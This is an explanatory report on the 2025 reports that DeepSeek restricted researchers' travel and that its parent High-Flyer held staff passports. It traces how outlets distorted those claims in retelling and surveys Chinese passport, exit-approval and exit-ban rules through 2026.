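# The 2025 reports that DeepSeek staff surrendered passports and faced travel limits

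## DeepSeek and the official attention it drew in early 2025

In mid-March 2025 the American technology news site The Information reported that executives of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, had barred some of its researchers from traveling abroad freely, and that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. NDTV and many other outlets repeated the claim. The article, *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (Osawa and Liu, 2025), also reported that the government of Zhejiang, the eastern province where the parent has its headquarters, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person.

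### The company, its owner and its province

DeepSeek develops large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Liang Wenfeng founded the company in 2023 and runs it. It was still small in early 2025, with about 130 employees and roughly 200 more at its parent, according to The Decoder, a German AI news site. The parent, High-Flyer, is a hedge fund that Liang co-founded in 2015 and that trades using mathematical algorithms instead of human analysis, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025).

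In early 2025, much of what outsiders knew about Liang came from people who had worked with him. *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, drew on interviews with a dozen former employees and with people in the quantitative-fund business. Liang grew up in a village in the southern province of Guangdong, took engineering degrees at Zhejiang University and became a billionaire through High-Flyer. A former employer described him as "low-key and introverted", and as of late February 2025 he had not spoken to a journalist since the previous July.

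Liang's fund, High-Flyer, paid for DeepSeek's research. One of its top executives said in 2020 that the fund was putting 70 per cent of its revenue back into the business, mostly into AI. In 2020 and 2021 it spent 1.2 billion yuan (about $165 million) on two computing clusters. The second contained around 10,000 A100 chips, Nvidia processors suited to training AI models, which were already running when the United States banned their export to China in 2022. Purchases on that scale by a trading firm drew the attention of China's securities regulators. A person with direct knowledge of their thinking told Reuters that they wanted to know why the fund needed so many chips and how the market would be affected. The regulators looked into the matter before DeepSeek existed and decided not to intervene.

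Sources differ on the legal name of DeepSeek's owner. Fortune (2026) gives it as Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management, while Matthew Brazil (2025), in *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns*, traces DeepSeek to the Ningbo High-Flyer Quantitative Investment Management Partnership. Ningbo is in Zhejiang, so both names point to the same province. DeepSeek had no outside investors in early 2025. It first took outside money in 2026, as Yang, Liu and Osawa reported in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*.

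DeepSeek and High-Flyer both have their offices in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, which is the most obvious reason the provincial government figures in this story. Brazil, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, reports that local and national authorities sponsor a science and technology corridor in western Hangzhou, and that a municipal plan of December 2021 calls for the city to cultivate private AI companies. The provincial government, Zhejiang University and the internet company Alibaba together set up Zhejiang Lab, a large research institute that also funds and recruits for AI work in the province. These ties give the province a strong interest in its most famous start-up. They are evidence of closeness but weaker evidence of control, because Brazil identifies no provincial shareholding in either company and no rule that would entitle Zhejiang to choose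 their investors.

### The R1 model

DeepSeek, the research arm of a hedge fund, drew official attention with R1, a model it released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. DeepSeek built it on V3, a general-purpose model released the month before. R1 could compete with the best American systems of the time. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, a figure nobody outside the company could check, while outside estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4 ran to $100 million. DeepSeek's prices were easier to verify, and the brokerage Bernstein estimated that they were between a twentieth and a fortieth of OpenAI's for equivalent models.

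Within two weeks, the company's chatbot had passed ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store, Fortune (2025) reported. The article called Liang "a relatively unknown figure" until the week before. Investors feared that AI might need far fewer expensive chips than they had assumed. American technology shares lost about a trillion dollars, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day sell-off in its history.

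DeepSeek also released R1 as an open-weight model, meaning that it published the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can download them for free and run the model on their own hardware, without asking DeepSeek's permission or sending it any data. OpenAI kept the weights of its competing models private.

There was still reason to worry about DeepSeek's researchers talking to foreigners, who already had the model weights, because the weights are only the end result. Brazil noted that, as of mid-February 2025, DeepSeek had not released its training data or the code it used to train V3. Its research papers described several of the techniques that kept costs down, such as dividing a model into specialised parts and activating only those that a query needs. Its staff held the rest of the know-how, including whatever they were trying for the next model.

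R1 mattered politically largely because of the American chip embargo. Washington had restricted exports to hold back Chinese AI, but a Chinese firm had nearly caught up with its American rivals using less powerful chips than theirs. Liang himself thought the embargo was a real constraint. He told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that "our problem has never been funding" but access to high-end chips. In Beijing, however, R1 strengthened the belief that China could out-innovate the United States. By late February, at least 13 city governments and 10 state-owned energy companies said that they had put DeepSeek's models into their systems. Other countries, including South Korea and Italy, removed the app from their national app stores over privacy concerns.

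### From the premier's meeting to the funding report

Officials began to favour DeepSeek slightly before it became famous. On 20 January, the day of R1's release, Liang attended a meeting in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang took comments on the government's annual work report. According to state media accounts cited by Dawn, Liang represented the AI sector, ahead of the leaders of much better-known firms.

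Liang was then invited to an international AI summit that France was hosting in Paris on 10 and 11 February. On 4 February, President Macron's office spoke of "talks" about hosting him, as Rojas (2025) reported in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit*. On the eve of the event, the Indian news site DT Next still listed him as invited, with his attendance unclear. TMTPost published an item titled *DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng Attends AI Summit in Paris* (2025), but its text mentions only the invitation. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that he had declined.

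Why he declined is less clear. He avoided publicity at home and may not have wanted to share a stage with heads of government, but officials may equally have told him to stay away. China did not boycott the summit, since Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing went as Xi Jinping's special representative, as Dang reported in *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit*.

A week later Liang did attend a more important gathering, this one in China. Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025) reports that Xi met leaders of private companies in Beijing on 17 February. The founders of Huawei and Xiaomi and many others also attended this symposium, which later coverage often calls "Liang's meeting with Xi". Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) names DeepSeek among the companies that sent representatives but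 does not name Liang. The Standard's *DeepSeek founder confirmed in the meeting with Xi* quotes a social media account belonging to the state broadcaster that confirmed he was there.

RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, took Liang's attendance as proof that the Chinese government had made AI a core part of its national strategy. The guest list also included Jack Ma of Alibaba, who had long been out of public view after the authorities halted his finance company's share sale in 2020. RIETI interpreted his return as a shift from strict regulation towards support. Liang's invitation is consistent with both interpretations, but does not by itself show that anyone had put DeepSeek under supervision.

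On 19 February, two days after the symposium, Osawa and Liu, who would also write the March article on travel, reported in The Information that DeepSeek was considering raising outside money for the first time. According to their article, DeepSeek had done without investors partly to avoid pressure to turn its research into products too quickly. But the rush of new users had caused outages, and the company needed more chips and servers. The Edge Malaysia's *DeepSeek's outside funding draws interest from Alibaba, Chinese state funds* (2025), a Reuters summary of the article, lists Alibaba, the sovereign wealth fund China Investment Corporation and the National Social Security Fund as interested investors. Executives at DeepSeek and High-Flyer were also discussing whether to shift from research towards earning revenue and, eventually, a profit.

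Within a day, an unnamed insider at DeepSeek denied the story to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, calling it just a "rumor", as Xu (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Source Denies Chinese AI Startup Is Mulling Outside Funding, Report Says*. Both the story and the denial relied on anonymous sources, and DeepSeek gave Reuters no comment. Investors were clearly trying to get in. The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025), published on 1 March, describes the firm as turning away visitors and potential investors at its door. A provincial government that wanted to vet investors would have had plenty of them to examine, whether or not Liang meant to take their money.

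The first report of a state restriction on DeepSeek itself appeared in the last week of February. A person familiar with official thinking told Reuters that Beijing had instructed the company not to engage with the media without approval, and that the authorities had asked Liang to keep a low profile because too much hype would draw unnecessary attention. The report relied on this one unnamed source, and China's cabinet and commerce ministry did not respond to questions. Liang's silence does not show whether the report was accurate, because he had stopped giving interviews seven months earlier, long before officials had any such reason to silence him.

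### The Wall Street Journal on travel to the United States

The broadest claim about travel came on Friday 28 February (already 1 March in Asia), when the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling the country's leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the story in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) and asked the White House and China's State Council Information Office for comment, but neither responded immediately.

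The guidance reached executives at leading companies in AI and other strategically sensitive industries, such as robotics. Officials discouraged them from traveling to the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Those who went anyway had to report their plans before leaving and, after returning, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* lists Shanghai, Beijing and Zhejiang as the places where such directives had been issued, and notes that Zhejiang is home to both Alibaba and DeepSeek.

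The Journal's sources gave several reasons for the policy. Officials feared that experts abroad would give away confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that a foreign government might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip in negotiations between Washington and Beijing. Canada had set a precedent in 2018 by arresting Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the telecommunications company Huawei, at the request of the United States. The Reuters summary includes only these two fears, but The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* adds that American companies might obtain Chinese technology by buying the firms that owned it or licensing it from them, and that skilled people might move abroad for good.

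Retellings of the story used different verbs for what the officials were doing. Timsina's version used "instructing", The Decoder used "advising", and GZERO Media's short item *China warns AI executives over US travel* used "warning". The fuller accounts agree that there was no formal ban. In the Journal's account, officials advised people to avoid certain trips but did not forbid them. The duty to report before and after a trip gave this advice some force, since anyone who ignored it would have to explain the trip to the officials who had given it.

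Two examples accompanied the account. The founder of another major Chinese AI start-up, whom the Journal did not name, had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 on instructions from Beijing, and Liang had refused the Paris invitation. Timsina reports Liang's refusal without giving a cause, whereas Asia Business Daily presents it as a result of the guidance. The advice would have covered the Paris trip because France is an American ally, but the unnamed founder's case is the stronger example because only it comes with a statement that officials intervened.

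Liang is also the only person from DeepSeek who appears in these versions of the story. The Journal reported what officials told prominent people across the industry about visiting the United States and its allies. About two weeks later, The Information was the first to report what DeepSeek's managers told their researchers about any travel abroad.

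## What The Information reported and how the claims changed in retelling

The Information published the article on the morning of Friday 14 March 2025, Pacific time, two weeks after the Wall Street Journal's story about travel advice. The article, by Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu, made three separate claims. It attributed the actions on travel to DeepSeek's executives, those on passports to its parent, High-Flyer, and those on investors to the government of Zhejiang. The article is behind a paywall. Its free opening covers travel and investors, but most people learned about the passports from other outlets' summaries.

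### The limits on travel

Osawa and Liu wrote in The Information that in recent weeks "company executives have forbidden" some of the staff who research and develop DeepSeek's models "from traveling abroad freely". They credited three people familiar with the company. These could be current or former employees, investors or recruiters, and all three may have heard it from the same person. Three sources still make a simple misunderstanding less likely than one would.

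The original wording is narrower than most of the retellings. It covers only some model researchers, so other staff, and perhaps most of the researchers, may have been able to travel as before. Being unable to travel "freely" could mean needing a manager's approval for a conference visit or having every request refused.

Nobody reported exactly how many people the executives had restricted. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, one of the fuller free summaries, called the number unclear. DeepSeek had about 130 staff, so "some" of the model researchers could mean five people or several dozen. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, from May 2026, put the group at "a handful of DeepSeek staff" but gave no source for the estimate. Nobody reported how long the limits would last or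 whether the executives later lifted them.

The largest gap in the reporting concerns the government's role. The Decoder wrote that it was unconfirmed whether the restrictions came from DeepSeek's management or from official directives. Osawa and Liu named the executives who, according to three sources, gave the order to the researchers, but those executives could have been passing on an official instruction. It remained unclear whether an official had asked for the restrictions, hinted at them or known nothing about them.

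### The passports

The hedge fund High-Flyer was said to be holding the passports. The American technology site TechCrunch picked up the story within a day, and DigiBangla Tech's *China's Tightened Tactics on AI* (2025), a summary of TechCrunch's item, says the fund kept some employees' passports, which limited their travel. NDTV added that the fund was holding the documents of key employees, especially in research and development, so that they could not leave the country "without approval", but did not specify whose approval.

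This is passport holding, in which an employer keeps an employee's passport and the employee must ask for it before going abroad. It makes a travel rule much easier to enforce, because someone without a passport cannot board an international flight, whereas a manager who only forbids trips has to trust people to obey or find out afterwards that they did not. It also fits the word "freely", because the employer can return the passport for a trip it approves.

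The reason given for the restrictions comes from a passage that other outlets quoted. *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports*, The Verge Today's copy of a short item by Verge reporter Kylie Robison, says the restrictions were meant to prevent leaks of "confidential information that could constitute trade secrets or even state secrets". Robison credited this explanation to The Information and its three anonymous sources, presumably the same three people who described the travel limits. Her item does not make clear whether all three also confirmed that passports were surrendered. She also wrote that DeepSeek itself took the passports, while TechCrunch and NDTV reported that High-Flyer did.

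The phrase "state secrets" is weak evidence of an official order. A trade secret belongs to a business, while a state secret is information the government protects for national security. According to the quoted passage, the information only "could" be either. DeepSeek, whose work had just become a matter of national pride, had its own reasons to worry about both. It would lose its technical lead if a trade secret got out and might anger the authorities if a state secret did.

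### The screening of investors

Osawa and Liu, citing two people with knowledge of the situation, reported that the Zhejiang government had begun screening "any potential investors" before letting them meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. Different sources had described the travel limits. Of the claims that other outlets took from the article, this is the only one that involves action by a public authority.

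According to the claim, a fund that wanted a stake in DeepSeek would have to satisfy provincial officials before it could meet Liang Wenfeng or his colleagues. No outlet reported which office did the vetting, what it looked for or whether it turned anyone away. The Decoder inferred that the province wanted to prevent data leaks and unauthorised acquisitions. Both motives are plausible, since investors normally ask to see a company's finances and technology before they buy into it, and that process begins with a meeting.

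It is also unclear whether DeepSeek minded the screening. Firstpost's *Why DeepSeek has banned its employees from leaving China* (2025), an Indian explainer published on 17 March, cited reports from the previous week that Liang was hesitant to bring in new owners who might affect how he ran the business. Investors were already approaching DeepSeek, so he may have welcomed officials reducing their number, or even asked them to do it. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026, so no 2025 deal shows how the screening worked in practice.

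### Reuters and the other relays

Reuters repeated The Information's findings and credited them, so its story is not independent confirmation. The blog dipakraj9801 summarised the item as "Reuters reported quoting The Information" and mentions no source, document or official comment that Reuters had found itself.

News agencies routinely summarize other outlets' exclusives, and sometimes they state that they haven't verified them. The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* carries Reuters' summary of a May 2026 Bloomberg report and includes a statement that Reuters could not immediately verify it. People who read the 2025 story second-hand rarely got such a warning.

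Many readers got the story third or fourth hand. *DeepSeek developers now under travel restrictions from China*, on the Ukrainian site Novyny.LIVE, credited Firstpost, which had credited Robison and The Information. Robison had credited The Information. *Key engineers of China's DeepSeek AI have had their passports confiscated*, on the Ukrainian site dev.ua, also goes back to The Information through Robison. All five accounts depend on what the same few anonymous people told Osawa and Liu, so they don't independently confirm the story.

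Twenty outlets that cite one article add no evidence to it, because they would have repeated the story just as readily if it were false. If a reader of the original article thinks the passport claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, learning that twenty newsrooms have summarised the article should not change that estimate. The estimate should rise only if one of them has found new evidence, such as another employee who describes the arrangement or a company notice that sets it out.

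Other outlets repeated the claims, which suggests that their editors trust The Information, but its record is better evidence of its reliability. The site later published several exclusives about DeepSeek. In August 2025 Osawa and Liu reported, citing three people, that the company would train some models on Huawei chips. The Information's list of its DeepSeek coverage shows that in April 2026 they and Jing Yang reported, citing five people, that DeepSeek was seeking outside capital, which it soon raised. A January 2026 prediction that the V4 model would arrive in the coming weeks was too early, since DeepSeek didn't release a preview until late April. On the whole, the record shows that the reporters have real access to people around the company. This is a reason to take the travel claims seriously, but it cannot replace a second, independent account.

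### How the wording changed

The most consequential change was in who had acted. Osawa and Liu wrote that company executives "have forbidden" certain trips. The Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* opens with the claim that "the Chinese government has confiscated the passports" of DeepSeek employees, but two paragraphs later it attributes the confiscation to High-Flyer. A reader who stopped at the opening would have thought the state had seized the passports, though nobody had reported that.

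The original article made it easy to mistakenly attribute the passport restrictions to the government. Its headline describes DeepSeek as "Being Closely Guarded" without saying by whom, and its opening lists both the executives' travel limits and the province's investor screening as examples of "restrictions on how the company operates". TechCrunch may have contributed to the error. The Asia Business Daily cites it as saying that the Chinese government had imposed stringent new controls on DeepSeek, and DigiBangla Tech's summary of the TechCrunch item likewise says the company works under "stringent government regulations". Firstpost used a vaguer phrase, "government-influenced regulations", and attributed it to The Information.

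Other outlets kept High-Flyer in the story but described it as acting under orders. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* attributes the restrictions to the authorities in its headline, and its text says High-Flyer "has been compelled to store employees' documents". Compulsion is possible, but ForkLog cited only The Information and added no new evidence. The Decoder had read the same reporting as leaving the origin of the rules, the main open question, unconfirmed.

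Some retellings also made the limits broader or stricter. The Decoder dropped the word "some" and wrote that "Deepseek employees working on AI models must surrender their passports", which takes in the whole research staff. Dev.ua wrote that the engineers had "lost the right to leave the country", which suggests a legal ban at the border, while the original described a workplace rule. A few versions softened the limits instead. The dipakraj9801 blog said DeepSeek had asked some staff to avoid going overseas, which makes the order sound like a request. Firstpost wrote that the company had "asked" key employees to refrain from foreign trips, but a few paragraphs later it described employees as "prohibited from travelling outside of China".

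Other outlets also exaggerated the investor claim. NDTV changed one province's government to "the Chinese government" and the screening of people before a meeting to "a direct role in deciding who can invest". Firstpost and the Asia Business Daily made much the same change. Officials who can keep an investor out of a meeting have some influence over who invests, but Osawa and Liu's sources had not described the much larger power to choose a company's shareholders.

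The phrase "national treasure" changed the most in retelling. The Information opened by writing that DeepSeek's sudden fame had earned it "a status akin to national treasure", which was the reporters' own comparison. NDTV and Firstpost attributed the label to Xi Jinping's administration. Jain's *China Declares DeepSeek a National Treasure, Imposes Travel Ban on Engineers* attributed both the declaration and the travel ban to China in its headline, although the article itself said that DeepSeek was withholding the passports. The Asia Business Daily was more careful, writing only that some reports suggested the leadership had used the term. None of these outlets named an official who had used it, cited a document that contained it or gave a date. An official title would imply that Beijing had formally taken DeepSeek under its protection, and readers could then reasonably suppose that the travel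 limits also came from Beijing.

NDTV wrote that Robison had "cited three unnamed sources" for the purpose of the travel ban, but did not say that they were The Information's sources. A reader comparing the two outlets could therefore count six anonymous sources instead of three. Firstpost put Robison's own sentences in quotation marks and credited them to The Information, so readers took a summary for the original report.

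### How the dates moved

The Asia Business Daily said TechCrunch and others reported the confiscations on 22 March, but DigiBangla Tech had already summarised TechCrunch's item on 15 March. The wrong date does little harm beyond making one news story look like two.

Larger errors appeared in 2026. Bloomberg reported on 26 May that Chinese authorities were requiring important AI staff at private companies to get approval before going abroad, and several sites mentioned DeepSeek as background. The Next Web wrote that the controls had begun at DeepSeek "earlier this year", in March, shortly after the R1 model upset assumptions about computing power. R1 came out in January 2025, so the year is wrong. The mistake shortens the gap between the DeepSeek controls and the Bloomberg report from fourteen months to two, which makes the approval requirement look like the next step in a rapid crackdown.

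AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* says High-Flyer began holding passports in December 2025, but coverage from March 2025, nine months earlier, had already reported the practice. The article credits the December date to Bloomberg in one passage and in another to Greatandhra, an Indian news site, which it describes as "tracing back to earlier coverage". Mentat's *Passports to the firm* repeats the date. High-Flyer might have collected more passports that winter, but neither site offers evidence that it did.

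AI Tool Briefing also wrote that executives had lost their passports, whereas Osawa and Liu had reported that executives imposed the limits on researchers. The site then described an "official line" under which China treats the weights of advanced models much like nuclear know-how, again without naming an official. It would be odd to apply that policy to DeepSeek, which releases its weights publicly.

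### Requests for comment

DigiBangla Tech reported that TechCrunch asked DeepSeek about the story in March 2025, but recorded no answer. Osawa and Liu may well have approached the company before publishing, as reporters usually do, but none of the outlets that summarised their article mentioned a reply. Those outlets also did not mention any request for comment to High-Flyer or the Zhejiang government, or a response from either.

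The later requests for comment concerned Bloomberg's May 2026 report on a government approval rule. *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond before publication. The Next Web found no public comment from DeepSeek or from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, by that evening in Beijing. According to Mentat, the Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied the report. The lack of comment on that rule has little bearing on whether High-Flyer was holding passports a year earlier.

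AI Tool Briefing argued that DeepSeek's silence was "itself signal", because a company able to object to such a policy would have done so. But DeepSeek does not normally speak up, so its silence is weak evidence. In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, a November Bloomberg column, Thorbecke (2025) noted that Liang had made no public appearance since meeting Xi in February and that the company had skipped nearly all the major technology conferences. A public warning about AI's effects on society from one of its representatives, Chen Deli, was unusual enough to prompt the column.

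In June 2025, amid American allegations that DeepSeek passed users' data to China, the company did not answer questions about its privacy practices, the Bangkok Post reported. It stayed silent even though it could lose customers by doing so, and it would probably ignore questions about passports whether the story was true or false. Its failure to answer them is therefore almost no evidence either way.

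There is one exception to this habit, and it slightly supports the travel story. An unnamed insider quickly denied The Information's February report on outside investment, so someone at the company was evidently willing to contradict these reporters. The accounts that followed the March article included no similar denial. But if Reuters was right about Beijing's instruction on dealing with the media, an insider who knew the passport story was false would by then have had good reason to keep quiet.

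## Held passports, travel advice, prior approval and exit bans

News reports about Chinese AI staff use the word "ban" for four restraints. An employer may keep a passport, officials may advise against a trip, the authorities may require permission for each trip, or the state may stop someone at the border. An employee who defies a company's travel rule risks being fired, while someone who sneaks across the border despite a state order can go to prison.

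### Passport holding

Any employer can try to hold its employees' passports, and needs only their compliance to succeed. This can stop them from going abroad, because Articles 11 and 12 of the *Exit and Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012), passed by China's legislature, the National People's Congress, require citizens to show a valid passport or other travel document to leave the country.

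Chinese law gives a private employer no clear right to keep an employee's passport. Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Passport Law of the People's Republic of China* (2006), no organization or individual may "illegally hold or detain any passport". Article 15 lets courts, prosecutors, the police, state security organs and administrative supervisors seize the passports of people involved in a case if the case requires it, but it gives a hedge fund no such power. Human Rights Watch relied on the same two articles in *China: Passports Arbitrarily Recalled in Xinjiang* to argue that even the police had no legal basis for collecting residents' passports wholesale.

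Still, the law does not define "illegally", so an employer could claim that staff had handed over their passports willingly, for safekeeping. An employee who disagreed would have little leverage under the law, because the penalties in Articles 17 to 20 are for fraud, forgery, the use of false documents and misconduct by passport officials, not for keeping someone else's passport.

A private company can punish an employee who refuses to hand over a passport, for example by denying a promotion or dismissing them, but only the state can cancel the passport. According to *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022), police in Ili, a prefecture in Xinjiang, ordered all residents in April 2015 to hand in their ordinary passports and warned that they would invalidate those of anyone who refused. An employee whose company holds their passport cannot easily get a second one, because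 falsely reporting the first as lost could bring a fine of 2,000 to 5,000 yuan for obtaining a passport by deception.

State-sector employers have long held staff passports as a routine practice. Nye and Sun (2026), in *Beijing Entrenches Asymmetric Closed-Door Strategy*, describe the rules using internal documents from 2015 to 2017, including one from Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. Registered staff hand over their passports and their permits for Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan to the personnel department. They must apply separately for each private trip and get new approval to change the itinerary. Officials at or above the rank of deputy bureau chief generally get approval only in special circumstances. By 2023, some workplaces also required a signed confidentiality pledge or a colleague to act as guarantor.

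Nye and Sun trace these rules to an early-2010s campaign against "naked officials", senior cadres whose spouses and children had moved abroad. The Communist Party saw such families as a sign of disloyalty and a way for foreigners to apply pressure. Control can also begin at the passport application. Song notes that certain public servants and employees of state-owned firms must attach their employer's opinion, and that people commonly understand the employer's approval to be essential.

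A state university or ministry that holds its employees' passports is therefore acting both as an employer, by keeping the document, and as part of the state, by granting or refusing the trip. On its own authority, a private company can only keep the passports.

### Travel advice

Travel advice discourages a trip without forbidding it, and any official with access to a person can give it. The clearest case in AI is the guidance on visits to the United States that the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025.

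One form of travel advice now has a written legal basis. On 31 July 2026 the government announced that Premier Li Qiang had signed new rules on leaving and entering the country, according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). The rules are Order 841 of the State Council, China's cabinet, and took effect on 15 September. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text with a translation. Article 2 requires the foreign affairs and tourism ministries and China's embassies to publish warnings about dangers abroad, such as wars, crime and epidemics. Immigration officers must pass these warnings on to people bound for high-risk countries and, when necessary, dissuade them from going to the most dangerous ones. The article sets no penalty for people who go anyway.

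The 2025 guidance to AI leaders does not fit this description well. Officials gave it privately to selected people, and they worried about what travelers might reveal as well as what might happen to them. The guidance seems to have relied on the officials' influence rather than any published rule. A founder who wants state customers, or who knows that the same government can order an exit ban, has good reason to follow advice that is formally optional.

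### Prior approval

Under prior approval, a named person must get permission from the authorities before each trip abroad. Most Chinese citizens no longer need this permission. Song writes that China once required everyone to obtain an exit visa but has since dropped the requirement.

People who handle state secrets are the main exception. Before the legislature passed the 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law, the South China Morning Post reported that all state employees with access to confidential information would need approval to travel overseas, including for a period after they left or retired. The State Council's implementing rules of July 2024 also require prior approval for staff entrusted with classified information, according to Probe International's *China details expanded law on state secrets with focus on data security* (2024).

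Whether this applies to a DeepSeek researcher depends on what counts as a state secret. Under Article 2 of the *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in NPC Observer's Chinese text, a state secret must bear on national security and interests, be designated through a legal procedure, and be restricted to a limited group for a limited time. Nobody has reported that the authorities designated any of DeepSeek's work in this way or classed its researchers as secret-handling staff.

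An executive at a well-known Chinese AI chip company told the newspaper cited in Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026) that its employees who handle secrets, himself included, had been under exit restrictions for several years and needed strict approval even to visit Hong Kong. He is a single unnamed source at an unnamed company, but if he is right, parts of the AI industry required prior approval before the reports that drew attention to it.

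### Bloomberg's reports of May and September 2026

Those reports came from Bloomberg. The first, *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* (26 May 2026), cited people familiar with the matter. It reported that government agencies had begun requiring people in advanced AI work to get approval before going abroad if the agencies considered them strategically important. The agencies had informed start-up founders, researchers and executives at private firms "such as" Alibaba and DeepSeek.

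Bloomberg's sources asked for anonymity, and it did not say how many there were or name anyone on the list. The industry ministry did not answer a faxed request for comment. Bloomberg said it was unclear how widely the curbs would apply, how senior a person had to be, or which roles the authorities might add. According to the sources, officials chose people by judging their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. One DeepSeek engineer could therefore need permission to travel while a colleague did not.

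According to the same sources, some private-sector AI engineers had been required for some time to report their travel plans to the authorities, though they did not necessarily need approval. An engineer who only had to report a trip could leave unless an official objected. The 2026 change requires approval first, so officials who are slow or overcautious can block a trip by not replying.

Bloomberg mentioned passports only when describing state-owned enterprises, which "are known to hold the passports of their senior executives". The Next Web nevertheless wrote in its summary that top researchers at private companies were surrendering passports to their employers, and called the arrangement an informal exit ban, which merges three restraints into one. Bloomberg had not reported that private companies collect passports, though some may well do so to make sure nobody leaves without approval.

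The second report followed on 28 September and concerned families. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a detailed summary on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives now needed government approval even for short trips abroad. Officials considered these executives' work vital to national security. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg at length, adds that two of the sources said agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' travel. The authorities planned to lengthen the list over time.

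Bloomberg's sources described no blanket ban on the listed people or their relatives, and it was unclear whether the rule covered every listed person's family. The Sing Tao executive's experience suggests it did not, because his wife and children could still travel and his children could apply to study abroad. The summaries mention DeepSeek only as a company whose staff already needed approval, so they do not show that any DeepSeek employee's family was affected. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, also on Newtalk, notes that older limits on scientists and state-firm executives sometimes extended to relatives.

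The legal basis is the weakest part of the story. 宋 and 管 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude in *841 号令深度解读* that Order 841 adds no general requirement for approval to leave the country. Some coverage presents the family rule as if it followed from the order, which had taken effect two weeks earlier. The secrecy rules could cover an executive who handles classified information, but there is no obvious reason why that person's child should need permission for a holiday.

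It is also unclear what happens if a listed person goes to the airport without approval. Neither report described a penalty. The authorities might rely on the employer to hold the passport or on the traveler's fear of the consequences. If border officers would turn the person back, that person is under an exit ban, and approval is a temporary exemption from it.

### Exit bans

An exit ban is a state order, enforced at the border, that stops a person from leaving the country. A private company cannot impose one, but it can ask a court to ban someone it is suing. Debts are a common reason for exit bans. Song reports that in the three years before March 2019, Chinese courts restricted 34,000 people who had failed to carry out court orders.

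Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law bars several groups from leaving China, including criminal suspects, people a court has stopped from leaving because of an unsettled civil case, and those who "may endanger national security or interests" in the judgment of a competent State Council department. This last ground requires neither a crime nor a lawsuit. Song found no authoritative definition of the danger, the interests or the departments, and notes that the authorities have used the provision against dissidents, human rights lawyers and their families, and independent economists.

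Officials enforce an exit ban by entering the person's name in the border control database, which stops them from leaving even with a valid passport. Most people learn of the ban only when they try to leave, according to Song, although a 1987 notice calls for telling them as early as possible. In theory, they can challenge a government agency's decision, but some never find out which agency made it. Evading the ban by crossing the border illegally is a crime if the circumstances are serious, and the maximum sentence is one year in prison in cases unrelated to terrorism.

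The best-known case in AI involves Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, two co-founders of Manus, which makes AI agents. Manus began in China but moved its legal home and about 40 core technical staff to Singapore in mid-2025, and Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state economic planner, summoned both men from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Financial Times based its report on three people with knowledge of the matter.

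The commission prohibited the sale on 27 April and ordered both companies to undo it. Nye and Sun write that the authorities imposed the bans under the Exit and Entry Administration Law during the investment review, but they do not say which clause applied. The national security clause is the most likely, since nobody reported a criminal charge or a civil suit against either founder. Bloomberg's sources said the approval rule for AI staff was not necessarily linked to the Manus affair.

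Order 841 has since added a ground that fits technology cases more closely. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other State Council departments stop a citizen from leaving the country if they have broken the rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The other bans in the article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. Under Article 6, the authority must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security. Officials could easily invoke that exception in a case about sensitive technology.

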